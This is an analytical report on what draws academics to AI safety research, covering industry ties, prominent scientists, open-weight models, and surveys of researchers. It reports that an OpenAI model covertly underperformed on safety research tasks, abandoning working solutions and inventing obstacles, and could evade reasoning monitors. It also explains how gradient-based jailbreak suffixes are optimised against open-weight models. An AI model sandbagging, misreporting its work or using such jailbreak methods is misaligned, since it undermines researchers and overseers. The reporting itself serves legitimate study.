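Industry could affect which topics academics choose through jobs, co-authorship and benchmarks. A doctoral student who expects to work for a company has a reason to learn what companies want. A professor with a company co-author may gain access to its models and will probably choose a question that interests both of them. Benchmarks matter because reviewers often want evidence that a new method beats the best existing one. If the best one is a company's large model, a university group can build on that model or move to a question that doesn't require beating it. How a finished chatbot fails is one such question, so industry's lead in building models may have pushed some academics towards safety.

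Direct company funding is less common than company co-authorship. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. The share that credited a company rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, public and nonprofit funders supported about five times as many papers as companies did. These are minimum figures, because authors don't always acknowledge support, and the data leave out NeurIPS.

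Company-funded papers get more attention, though. Gnewuch and Ruas class 12% of them as highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Companies may fund researchers who would have written influential papers anyway. But a student looking for a promising topic sees the citations and not the reason for them, so the effect on the student's choice could be the same.

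Academics appear to have followed companies into language models. According to *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025), Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon published the most on the subject from 2019 into the early 2020s, but universities such as Tsinghua and Nanyang Technological University had overtaken them by 2024. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reviews studies suggesting that AI research as a whole has narrowed to fewer tasks and methods, especially in papers by companies or joint teams.

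None of this proves that companies redirected the academics. Language models worked extremely well, and professors might have moved to them even if a university had invented them. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that co-authorship redirected them. Among 20,549 papers from two large AI conferences, academics led most of the joint papers, and the content differed little. A better test would follow professors before and after their first paper with a company co-author and compare them with similar professors who never wrote one.

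If companies do draw academics towards their own safety topics, some problems will get much more attention than others. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* finds that the leading AI companies' safety papers concentrate on alignment and on testing models, and that few cover risks that appear after a product's release. It also finds hardly any company research on the safety of AI agents up to March 2025. An academic who chose topics based on company papers at that time would have had little reason to work on agents, even though agents soon became one of the main sources of serious incidents.

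### Did famous converts draw academics into AI safety?

Hinton and Bengio are among the most eminent computer scientists. Lovely, a journalist who interviewed Bengio, describes him as the second-most cited living scientist. In March 2023, Bengio was one of more than 1,000 experts who signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to advanced AI research, according to Fortune (2023). On 1 May, news broke that Hinton had left Google and wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May, both signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

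The timing fits the idea that Hinton's departure and the statement influenced other academics, but it fits the releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023 just as well. Hinton's departure and the statement came too late to affect more than a few papers at the 2023 conferences, but before the submission deadlines for all three conferences in 2024, when safety's share nearly tripled.

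Bengio's own account makes it harder to credit him with the increase. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he says that he long minimised colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing the work he loved, and that the release of ChatGPT changed his mind. The release may also have changed the minds of many less famous researchers, in which case their safety papers would have come after his public statements without being caused by them.

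Conference awards are closer to the prizes that Jin and colleagues studied, but they honour one paper instead of a scientist's body of work. In July 2024, ICML gave a best paper award to *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, on supervising AI models by having them argue before a judge. In April 2025, ICLR gave an outstanding paper award to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which showed that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a model's answer. Both awards came after the 2024 deadlines, so they can't have caused that year's jump. Students may have learned from them that safety papers can win the field's highest honours, which would help sustain the growth.

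An older award suggests that one prize isn't enough to draw many researchers into a topic. A paper on breaking defences against adversarial inputs won a best paper award at ICML in 2018, yet the three conferences accepted only nine safety papers the next year and 26 the year after. But many of the papers it inspired were probably about image classifiers, and the narrow definition of safety would exclude most of those.

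The public statements became much more frequent in the autumn of 2026. AFP (2026) reported in September that fears about AI had intensified after employees of major companies resigned, warning of threats to human life. Later that month, Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents had acted dangerously and against instructions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). In October, he and Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026).

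These sources show that the two men attracted public attention, but not what academics went on to study. Bengio's call on 8 October for safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies doesn't show this either, because it was aimed at company researchers. It could still affect universities if some of them become professors or supervise students. In the same piece, Bengio says that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, so he can now offer people jobs as well as an example to follow.

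Famous scientists probably have the most influence on people who already work with them. Researchers tend to follow their collaborators into new topics, and *Impactful scientists have higher tendency to involve collaborators in new topics* (2022) reports that highly cited scientists are especially likely to bring collaborators along. The 46 safety papers from Mila, the institute Bengio founded, are consistent with such local influence, but Mila is very large, and the conference classification doesn't show what share of its papers are about safety.

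LeCun would make a useful comparison because he shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but has publicly dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence. A researcher could list the people who had written papers with Bengio or LeCun before 2023, leave out anyone who had worked with both, and measure how the share of each group's papers about safety changed after that. If, to use invented numbers, the share rose from 2% to 12% for Bengio's former co-authors and from 2% to 7% for LeCun's, the difference-in-differences estimate of the effect of Bengio's change of mind would be 5 percentage points.

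The estimate would be too high if Bengio's co-authors were already more worried about AI than LeCun's, and too low if Bengio's statements also influenced LeCun's co-authors. It would also combine the effect of Bengio's example with that of the money and jobs he could offer. Looking separately at former co-authors who had left Montreal and never received funding from his organisations would help separate these effects.

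## Do tools, data and access to models decide what gets studied?

Researchers who want to take up a problem still need something to experiment on. When important tools in genetics and computer vision suddenly became cheap, researchers who had never used them soon published work that relied on them. This is good evidence that access affects what scientists study, though how far they moved from their earlier work is less clear. AI safety papers also multiplied soon after capable language models became free to download, but interest in language models of every kind was surging at the time.

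### Mice that came with conditions

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of engineered mice. In Cre-lox mice, scientists can turn a gene on or off in particular tissues. Oncomice carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer. DuPont's terms included a costly licence, yearly reports and royalties on later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999 it signed agreements with NIH that let academics use the mice after filling in a one-page form and paying a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

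*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) used the agreements as a natural experiment, because they did not affect mice that scientists had made by other methods, such as knock-out mice, which have a disabled gene. Each mouse has a founding paper that later users normally cite, so citations show roughly who works with it. The study used difference-in-differences to compare citations before and after the agreements. Aghion's lecture slides, *Économie de la science* (2016), describe a sample of 28 Cre-lox mice, 102 oncomice and 2,041 mice that were knock-outs or had natural mutations. The results here come from the slides and may differ slightly from the published ones.

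| Citations to the founding paper | Change after the agreements, relative to other mice |
|---|---|
| All citations | 30% more |
| From senior authors who hadn't cited it before | 38% more |
| From senior authors who had cited it before | 14% more (not statistically significant) |
| With a subject keyword new to that mouse | 26% more |
| With only familiar keywords | 7% fewer (not statistically significant) |

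Citations rose by 47% for Cre-lox mice and 27% for oncomice. Cre-lox mice had been very hard to get, while scientists had already been sharing oncomice informally, so citations rose more where access changed more. This comparison is rough because it includes only 28 Cre-lox mice. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) report in an earlier draft with the same title that mouse geneticists had not expected the timing or scope of the agreements, which makes it less likely that scientists had planned their projects around them.

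The study counts authors as "new" if they are new to a particular mouse strain, even if they are cancer biologists who have worked with twenty others. It therefore shows that access changes which materials scientists use and which questions they ask with them, but not that anyone changed field. The estimate may also be somewhat too high, because some laboratories may have switched from knock-out to Cre-lox mice, which would have raised citations in one group and lowered them in the other.

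### A sensor made for video games

In November 2010 Microsoft began selling Kinect, a $150 sensor that let people control a games console by moving their bodies. Research cameras that captured movement in three dimensions cost $10,000 to $20,000, and scientists had to write much of their own software to interpret the images. An electronics firm offered a prize for a program that would connect Kinect to other devices, and a Spanish student won it within a week. Microsoft had not designed Kinect for academics, so its release wasn't a response to their growing interest in motion sensing.

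In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, Furman and Teodoridis (2020) followed computer scientists and electrical engineers from four years before the launch of Kinect to four years after. They matched people who worked on motion sensing with others who had similar output, numbers of co-authors and ranges of topics. The 12,549 researchers who had worked on motion sensing before the launch went on to publish 9% more papers than their matches and to cover 8% more topics a year. For the 9,590 who took up the subject only afterwards, both increases were 65%.

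Furman and Teodoridis identified the outsiders by the motion-sensing papers they published after the launch, so the 65% doesn't measure Kinect's effect on outsiders in general. Someone about to write many papers is more likely to include one on motion sensing. The outsiders also published 36% more on other subjects. Furman and Teodoridis take this as a sign that the technology helped all of the outsiders' work, but the same increase would be expected if the group included many people whose output was about to rise anyway.

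Their figures on newcomers avoid this problem. Among authors new to the database, the share with a motion-sensing paper in their first year was between 0.9% and 1.04% from 2007 to 2010. It rose to 1.3% in 2011, 1.8% in 2012 and 2.5% in 2014. The figures include no comparison topic, so other developments may have contributed, but the timing fits Kinect's release well.

Kinect was both cheap and easy to use, and the study can't fully separate the effects of the two. Furman and Teodoridis think ease of use mattered more, because the price of a camera was small next to the cost of running a laboratory, and a novice could now get usable data without specialist code. If they are right, a funder might attract more newcomers by paying for good software than for equipment. People who already specialised in motion sensing also benefited, and the most specialised among them broadened their work the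 most.

### Why some genes stay ignored

Zimmer (2018) reported in the *New York Times* that about 5,400 of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes had never been the main subject of a paper, while 2,000 genes accounted for 90% of recent studies. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, asked whether a gene's physical and biological properties alone could predict how much researchers study it.

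Researchers gave a statistical model 430 features of each gene, such as its length and how much protein cells make from it. The model's predicted ranking of genes by number of papers had a correlation of 0.64 with the true ranking, and a version with only 15 features reached 0.61. Many of the 15 features would have made a gene easier to study with the methods of the 1980s and 1990s. When the researchers added the number of papers on equivalent genes in animals, the correlation rose to 0.87. The 16% of genes that scientists had written about by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

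Stoeger and colleagues conclude that ease of experiment has guided research more than medical importance has. That goes a little beyond their evidence, because prediction doesn't establish a cause and several of the 15 features concern how badly the body tolerates mutations in a gene, which partly reflects its importance too. But they did run a good test of whether medical importance improves the prediction. The model predicted how much NIH money went to each gene with a correlation of 0.70, and adding thousands of known links between genes and diseases raised this only to 0.73.

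Better tools have not solved the problem. Experimental data that could have served as a starting point already existed for 83% of the genes without a paper of their own. A later study, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, finds that such genes drop out between genome-wide experiments and the reporting of results. Career risk may be one reason scientists avoid them. Doctoral students and postdocs who focused on poorly understood genes were 50% less likely to become independent researchers, according to Northwestern University's *Human Genes*. Part of that difference may arise because less promising students ended up with the obscure genes. Still, cheaper tools do little to attract researchers to a topic if working on it brings them too little credit.

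### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that AI research has a similar bias. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks, for example, were decades old when they took off around 2012, after researchers began running them on graphics processors, which were developed for video games. Hooker adds that specialised chips make unusual ideas increasingly expensive to pursue.

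*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to transformers, the design behind most current language models. Engineers now optimise chips for transformers, which could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, even if they would be better in the long run. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers also influence hardware, since those who write software for hardware still in development help to create a market for it.

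Hooker's evidence consists of historical cases, and people remember the neglected ideas that later turned out well, so the evidence doesn't show how many others deserved neglect. The argument still plausibly applies to AI safety, though. Researchers can use existing models and software to explain how a transformer works, but they may have to build a different kind of model before they can find out whether it would be easier to supervise.

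### What a downloaded model makes possible

Anyone can download, run, inspect and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes some of the world's most powerful AI systems as open-weight. Companies sell access to closed models through an interface that generally accepts a prompt and returns an answer.

| Experiment | Through a paid interface | With an open-weight model |
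|---|---|---|
| Count how often a model refuses harmful requests | Yes, if the provider's terms permit it | Yes |
| Read or change the model's internal state | No | Yes |
| Calculate which added text would best defeat a refusal | Only by trial and error | Yes |
| Train the model to misbehave in order to study it | Only if the provider offers training and permits this use | Yes |
| Repeat the test on the same model in five years | Only if the provider keeps it available | Yes |

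Jailbreaks show why the parameters matter. Suppose a model refuses a request x. An attacker looks for a string of extra characters s that makes the model likely to begin its answer with a compliant phrase y, such as "Sure, here is". This means minimising

$$L(s) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x, s)$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters. With the parameters, a researcher can calculate which changes to s should lower L and then test the most promising ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this with open-weight models and found that the resulting strings often worked on closed chatbots too. The free models therefore helped academics to find weaknesses in commercial ones.

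Releasing models openly also helps attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the model GLM 5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. A government that wants more safety research therefore has to weigh this risk before encouraging companies to release their strongest models.

### A cheaper first paper

A student who wanted to study a language model's internal workings in 2020 would probably have had to write code to extract and alter its internal states. TransformerLens, a free library that Neel Nanda released in 2022, does this in a few lines for many open-weight models. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a model's internal state into parts that people can interpret more easily. Few university groups could have paid to train the collection,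 which took more than a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3. A student can now download the trained autoencoders and begin with the analysis.

Attack benchmarks save newcomers the work of inventing a test and persuading reviewers that it is reasonable. HarmBench, released in February 2024, supplies 510 harmful behaviours to test and a model for detecting whether an attack has succeeded. Researchers with a new attack or defence can compare their results with published scores. This suits machine learning researchers well because they already write papers that make such comparisons. It also directs them towards whatever the benchmark measures.

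No one seems to have measured how many months these tools save or how many people would have stayed away without them. In the earlier example of ten researchers, lowering the penalty for switching from 5 points to 2 would lead two researchers to switch instead of none if the first few people make fast progress, but would make no difference if progress requires a critical mass. A software library could therefore help attract researchers to jailbreaks but do almost nothing for a subject where a lone newcomer has no earlier work to build on and no one to cite the result.

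### Did open-weight models cause the jump in 2024?

The three main machine learning conferences accepted 101 safety papers in 2023 and 370 in 2024. If open-weight models caused the increase, they should have been released shortly before the submission deadlines for the 2024 conferences.

| Conference | Submission deadline | Released since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | May 2023 | Meta's first LLaMA models |
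| ICLR 2024 | September 2023 | Llama 2, code for Zou and colleagues' attack |
| ICML 2024 | 1 February 2024 | Mistral 7B, Mixtral |
| NeurIPS 2024 | May 2024 | HarmBench, Llama 3 |

Llama 2 came out before the jump, so it could have contributed to it. The release included a chat version that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, which gave academics a modern safety-trained model they could examine directly. HarmBench could have affected only the last conference, and Gemma Scope can't have contributed because it came out after all the submission deadlines.

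Open-weight models were still much weaker than commercial ones. SemiAnalysis gives the largest version of Llama 2 a combined score of 39.9 on four benchmarks, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and finds that open-weight models closed that gap only in July 2024. If open-weight models helped anyway, many safety papers must have needed only a model that could hold a conversation and refuse a request.

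Public access to a model's parameters wasn't enough on its own to make safety research common. OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, in November 2019, but safety papers remained rare at the conferences for the next few years. GPT-2 couldn't hold a useful conversation and had no safety training to attack, so many of the later experiments would have made little sense on it.

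The main alternative explanation is that safety research grew because language-model research was growing quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15% of language-model papers are about safety in both years and that no other papers are. If language-model papers go from 10% to 28% of all accepted papers, safety's share rises from 1.5% to 4.2%, which matches the real increase, even though safety is no more popular among people who study language models. Counting the language-model papers at the same conferences would show how much of the rise this explains.

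Even then, open-weight models might have caused part of the wider surge. A better test would divide the safety papers into those that need a model's parameters and those that need only its answers. If the first group grew fivefold, from 40 papers to 200, and the second grew threefold, from 20 to 60, that would be some evidence that access mattered beyond the general enthusiasm. The comparison would understate the effect if researchers also used free models for experiments they could have run through a paid interface.

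The release of LLaMA came closest to a natural experiment like Kinect. Meta offered it only to approved researchers in February 2023, but somebody posted the parameters online about a week later. The leak wasn't a response to academic demand for safety research, but GPT-4 came out in the same month, which makes the leak's effect hard to measure.

Interpretability and training methods for alignment, which usually require access to a model's parameters, make up 48% of the safety papers from 2019 to 2026. Without open-weight models, university researchers could have done little of this work on modern language models. Some could still have worked on safety by studying chatbots through paid interfaces. Access therefore probably affected which safety problems academics chose more than how many academics chose safety.

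### Why some safety subjects stayed rare

Academics would need a company's cooperation to study how its unreleased models behave or what its AI agents do inside the company. Much of the work on control, scheming and model organisms needs no special access, so limited access is not enough to explain the lack of papers on those topics. Making a model organism requires an open-weight model and enough computing power to retrain it. *AI Control* (2023), by Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, used two commercially available models. GPT-4 wrote code that might contain deliberate sabotage, and the weaker GPT-3.5 helped catch it.

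The lack of standard tests is a more likely obstacle. Someone who studies control has to invent the experiment and convince reviewers that the result would apply to a model that really was dishonest, and there is rarely an accepted score to beat. However, people build benchmarks when they expect others to use them, so the lack of a standard test could be a result of neglect as well as a cause.

The conference classification also makes these subjects look rarer because it gives each paper only one subject. A paper about a weak model supervising a strong one could fall under control, monitoring, safeguards or scalable oversight. If a tenth of the 416 papers in the last three categories were really about control, the total for control would rise from 9 to about 51, which is still only 2% of all safety papers. Control has also had little time to grow, since the paper by Greenblatt and colleagues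 that brought the term into wide use appeared only in December 2023.

### What universities still can't do

The size of a model limits who can study it. Running one takes roughly

$$M = N \times b$$

bytes of memory, where N is the number of parameters and b the number of bytes that store each one, usually two. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good graphics card. One with a trillion parameters needs 2,000 gigabytes, or 25 specialised processors with 80 gigabytes each. Retraining all of a model's parameters by the usual method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so even the small model then needs 128 gigabytes. Compression and partial retraining reduce these figures a good deal. Still, many groups that can find something interesting in a small model can't check whether it holds in a large one.

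Academics can sometimes make up for having fewer processors by training for longer. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) found in *$100K or 100 Days* that they could reproduce a billion-parameter model on 4 processors in 18 days, whereas its developers had used 64 processors for 3 days. That is feasible for a doctoral project, but it wouldn't be for a model hundreds of times larger.

Testing commercial models also carries a legal risk. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) note that companies' terms of service can forbid what a safety tester has to attempt, such as getting a chatbot to produce harmful material. A company can suspend the tester's account, and researchers also fear lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues propose that companies promise not to punish good-faith testing. Nobody knows how many projects this fear has prevented, because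 a student who is put off usually picks another topic. Running an open-weight model on a university computer avoids the risk of suspension, though its licence may still restrict some uses.

Open-weight models remain somewhat behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best closed models on the market. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, estimated a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. Developers may tune their models to the public questions, in which case the longer estimate is closer to the truth.

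A three-month lag matters little for studying how language models work in general, but it matters more for studying a new kind of misbehaviour that appears first in the strongest models, because academics also need months to run experiments and get a paper through review. All these estimates leave out models that companies use only internally.

Companies have begun to let outsiders examine their systems more closely, but they have mostly left out universities. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, none of which is a university. Such arrangements suit evaluators better than students, because OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication, which is a problem for a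 student who needs three papers to graduate. Academics might still benefit by working with an evaluator that already has access.

### AI assistants that do worse on safety research

Academics without internal access to an AI company can still use its models as research assistants. But in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra did worse on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when they presented it as research on making AI more capable. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

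At those rates, a safety researcher would need to give the model 1.6 times as much work to get the same number of items completed. That adds to the effort of studying a safety topic instead of another topic in machine learning. The figures come from one model on one set of tasks, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap, so the next model may behave differently. The problem was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring.

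Hidden underperformance could do more damage than a refusal. A student whose assistant refuses can use another model or write the code themselves, but one whose assistant quietly does poor work may conclude that the idea was bad and drop it. OpenAI's own monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Reading the model's written reasoning may not be a dependable check either. In a September 2026 safety overview, OpenAI found that Astra models could evade this kind of monitoring when testers told them to.

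A university group could check for the problem by giving the model the same task with and without the mentions of safety and comparing the results. This would work for ordinary programming, such as speeding up an interpretability library. It would be much harder for a project that trains a model to deceive its supervisors, because the task itself reveals the purpose.

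## Do arguments about risk change what researchers do?

A researcher can agree that a safety problem matters without wanting to work on it, or want to work on it without ever starting. Many surveys have measured agreement, but interest in doing the work is less well documented. No one seems to have tested, with a comparison group, whether hearing an argument about risk changes what researchers publish.

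### Interviews with 97 researchers

The most detailed evidence comes from Vael Gates, who interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 of them from researchers with papers submitted to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and added five experts whom others had recommended. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% of AI alignment.

Gates presented two arguments to the researchers. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. The researchers were fairly evenly split on both. Gates also asked many of them whether they would work on alignment, and emailed most of them five to six months later to ask what had changed.

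| Outcome | Researchers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their mind about something during the interview | 24 of 58 | 41% |
| Potentially interested in working on alignment | 13 of 55 | 24% |
| Reported a lasting effect on their beliefs months later | 42 of 82 | 51% |
| Reported a new action at work months later | 12 of 82 | 15% |

The first two shares are too high for the group as a whole because Gates did not ask everyone both questions. Gates tended not to ask about alignment work if someone had rejected the arguments or thought human-level AI would never arrive, and often skipped the question about changed minds if someone seemed frustrated. If none of the people who weren't asked about alignment work were interested in it, the 24% would fall to 13%.

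The follow-up figures are more reliable, because 82 of the 86 people Gates contacted replied. But the respondents were describing their own behaviour to the person who had tried to persuade them, and a "new action" could be anything from starting a project to mentioning the subject to a colleague. There was also no comparison group, and some of the 12 might have done the same thing without the interview.

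None of those 12 had voiced interest in alignment research during the interview, but the numbers are too small to show that stated interest doesn't predict action. Even if the 13 interested people had been just as likely to act as everyone else, there would be at least a one in ten chance that none of them were among the 12.

Researchers who accepted the arguments also weren't clearly more willing to work on alignment than those who didn't. Gates came to suspect that people had understood the question more practically, as whether they were free to take on an alignment project related to their current research. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Many of those who declined said that they had other skills and priorities, or that somebody else should solve the problem. This fits the evidence that researchers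 lose more by moving further from what they know.

Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments. The rank correlation was −0.37 among 67 people (negative because the top university is number 1), with a p-value of 0.0018. However, Gates looked through dozens of graphs and correlations without correcting for multiple tests. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, so this result would stay below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if Gates had run 27 tests or fewer. If the pattern is real, it should help safety research spread, since new topics mostly move from prestigious departments to less prestigious ones.

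### Which readings do researchers like?

Gates and Collin Burns also ran a small pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, in which 28 randomly selected conference authors read or watched introductions to AI safety. They rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The favourite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, on how AI systems change qualitatively as they grow. The least popular was a recorded talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI. Participants complained about philosophical and speculative writing and asked for empirical evidence.

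Gates and Burns concluded that technical material by machine learning researchers works best for this audience. Their study measured how much participants liked the material, not whether it persuaded them, though the conclusion may well be right. The part of Steinhardt's series that participants read says little about existential risk, so it is easier to agree with than Carlsmith's talk. Participants may also have been responding to the authors' standing in their field. They probably knew who was running the study, which may have helped Gates's own talk come second.

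A later experiment did measure changes in belief. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) randomly assigned 111 people with machine learning experience to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology: an argument about alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner and an older essay by Bill Joy. The fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading.

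Concern rose slightly, but Field found no statistically significant effect and little difference between the readings. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per reading. With groups that small, a comparison of final answers could easily miss a shift of half a point on the five-point scale. The result rules out a very large effect from a five-minute reading, but few people would have expected one. Russell's piece was the best received of the four readings, although it had ranked only fifth in the pilot.

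The Gates interviews and the pilot both took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when many researchers had never thought about the subject. The closest later equivalent is a series of one-on-one calls with 311 experienced machine learning professionals, held between December 2023 and June 2025 by Arkose, a nonprofit that has since closed for lack of funding. Arkose reported that 78% of them said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. But according to an earlier Arkose funding appeal, only 52% of professionals filled in the feedback form, and 79% of those reported an acceleration. That is 41% of everyone called, though the true figure could be much higher, depending on the people who didn't reply. People who agree to such a call are probably already curious about safety, so the calls may have sped up an existing interest rather than created one.

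### What researchers say in surveys

Most AI researchers say that safety deserves more attention. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 authors from six leading venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked about half of them this question, and 70% of those asked wanted safety to have a higher priority, up from 49% in a similar survey in 2016.

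Support is weaker when researchers are asked to choose one problem over another. Grace and colleagues also described to respondents Russell's worry that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Some 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems, and that answer matters most to someone deciding what to work on next year.

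Field's respondents were similarly divided. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated and 42% thought AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated, which suggests that agreeing with the first statement takes little conviction.

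Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. In the survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. People who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, because people don't read about subjects they find silly. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, many from a safety fellowship, who know the vocabulary and are worried about the risks, and this group alone could produce much of the correlation.

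The newest large survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), gives a very different impression. It covers 4,260 responses from June and July 2024, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. Asked in an open question what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

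O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets in public debate. They also criticise Grace's survey for asking researchers to estimate the probability of catastrophe, because this treats them as forecasters and doesn't let them frame the risks in their own way. Grace and colleagues varied the wording of their questions about extinction, and between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version, gave extinction at least a 10% chance. But all the versions asked about the same outcome, so varying the wording doesn't fully answer the criticism.

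The two surveys are compatible. A researcher may think there is a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction and still worry most about fake videos, which already exist. In Grace's survey, too, more people were seriously concerned about false information than about anything else on the list. A question about the single greatest worry also misses everyone who ranks safety second. But it probably better predicts what people will work on, because a researcher can think that dozens of problems deserve more attention but can study only a few.

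Those who reply to surveys may not be typical either. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors, and about 4% responded. Zhang and colleagues had a response rate of 17%. All these surveys also predate 2025. AI Impacts, which runs the series that Grace leads, held another round in 2024, but its *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists the results as coming soon.

### How large is the gap between support and work?

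Stated support for safety research was already high when safety papers were very rare. The figures below for safety's share of papers come from *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*

| Year | Researchers who want safety prioritised more | Safety's share of papers at three conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 49% | – |
| 2019 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 68% | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 70% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | – | 4.2% |
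| 2026 | – | 8.3% |

Researchers' support for safety research hardly changed between 2019 and 2023, though the 2019 survey defined safety differently from the others. The share of papers on safety grew fivefold over the same years and then nearly tripled in 2024, so changes in support don't explain the timing of that growth well. Support may have jumped after October 2023, but by at most 30 percentage points. More likely, many researchers already thought safety research was worthwhile in principle, and something else made it practical or rewarding.

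The table does not show hypocrisy, because the survey question was about how much *society* should prioritise safety research. Respondents could consistently answer "more" without changing topic themselves. If every respondent in 2023 had wanted safety's share to rise from 1.5% to 5%, all of them would have answered "more", yet only about one researcher in 30 would have needed to change topic.

Part of the gap also depends on how safety is defined. Zhang and colleagues described it as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at behaving as their operators intend. Under that broad definition, 15% of their respondents said they were very familiar with safety and had worked on it. In the same year, only 0.3% of conference papers met the narrow definition. The gap for that year is therefore 68% to 15% under the broad definition, or 68% to 0.3% under the narrow one.

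The gap between concern about safety and published work almost disappears when concern is measured by what people worry about most. In mid-2024, up to 7% of respondents to O'Donovan's survey named existential risk or alignment and control as their greatest worry, and safety made up 4.2% of that year's conference papers. By 2026, safety's share of papers was above 7%. The match may be partly luck, because the two samples differ and many safety papers have little to do with extinction. Still, it suggests that the share of people who put the problem first is a more realistic benchmark for published work than the share who would like to see more of it.

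### Turning a worry into tasks

Gates's interviewees wanted specific questions they could work on, and a research agenda tries to supply them. The best-known example in AI safety is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors published in 2016. It turned a general worry about accidents into five research problems, illustrated with a cleaning robot:

- Avoiding side effects: the robot shouldn't knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
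- Avoiding reward hacking: if it earns points for seeing no mess, it shouldn't simply close its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: it should learn what its owner wants even though the owner can check only a little of its work.
- Safe exploration: it can try out mopping techniques, but not with a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- Robustness to distributional shift: what it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

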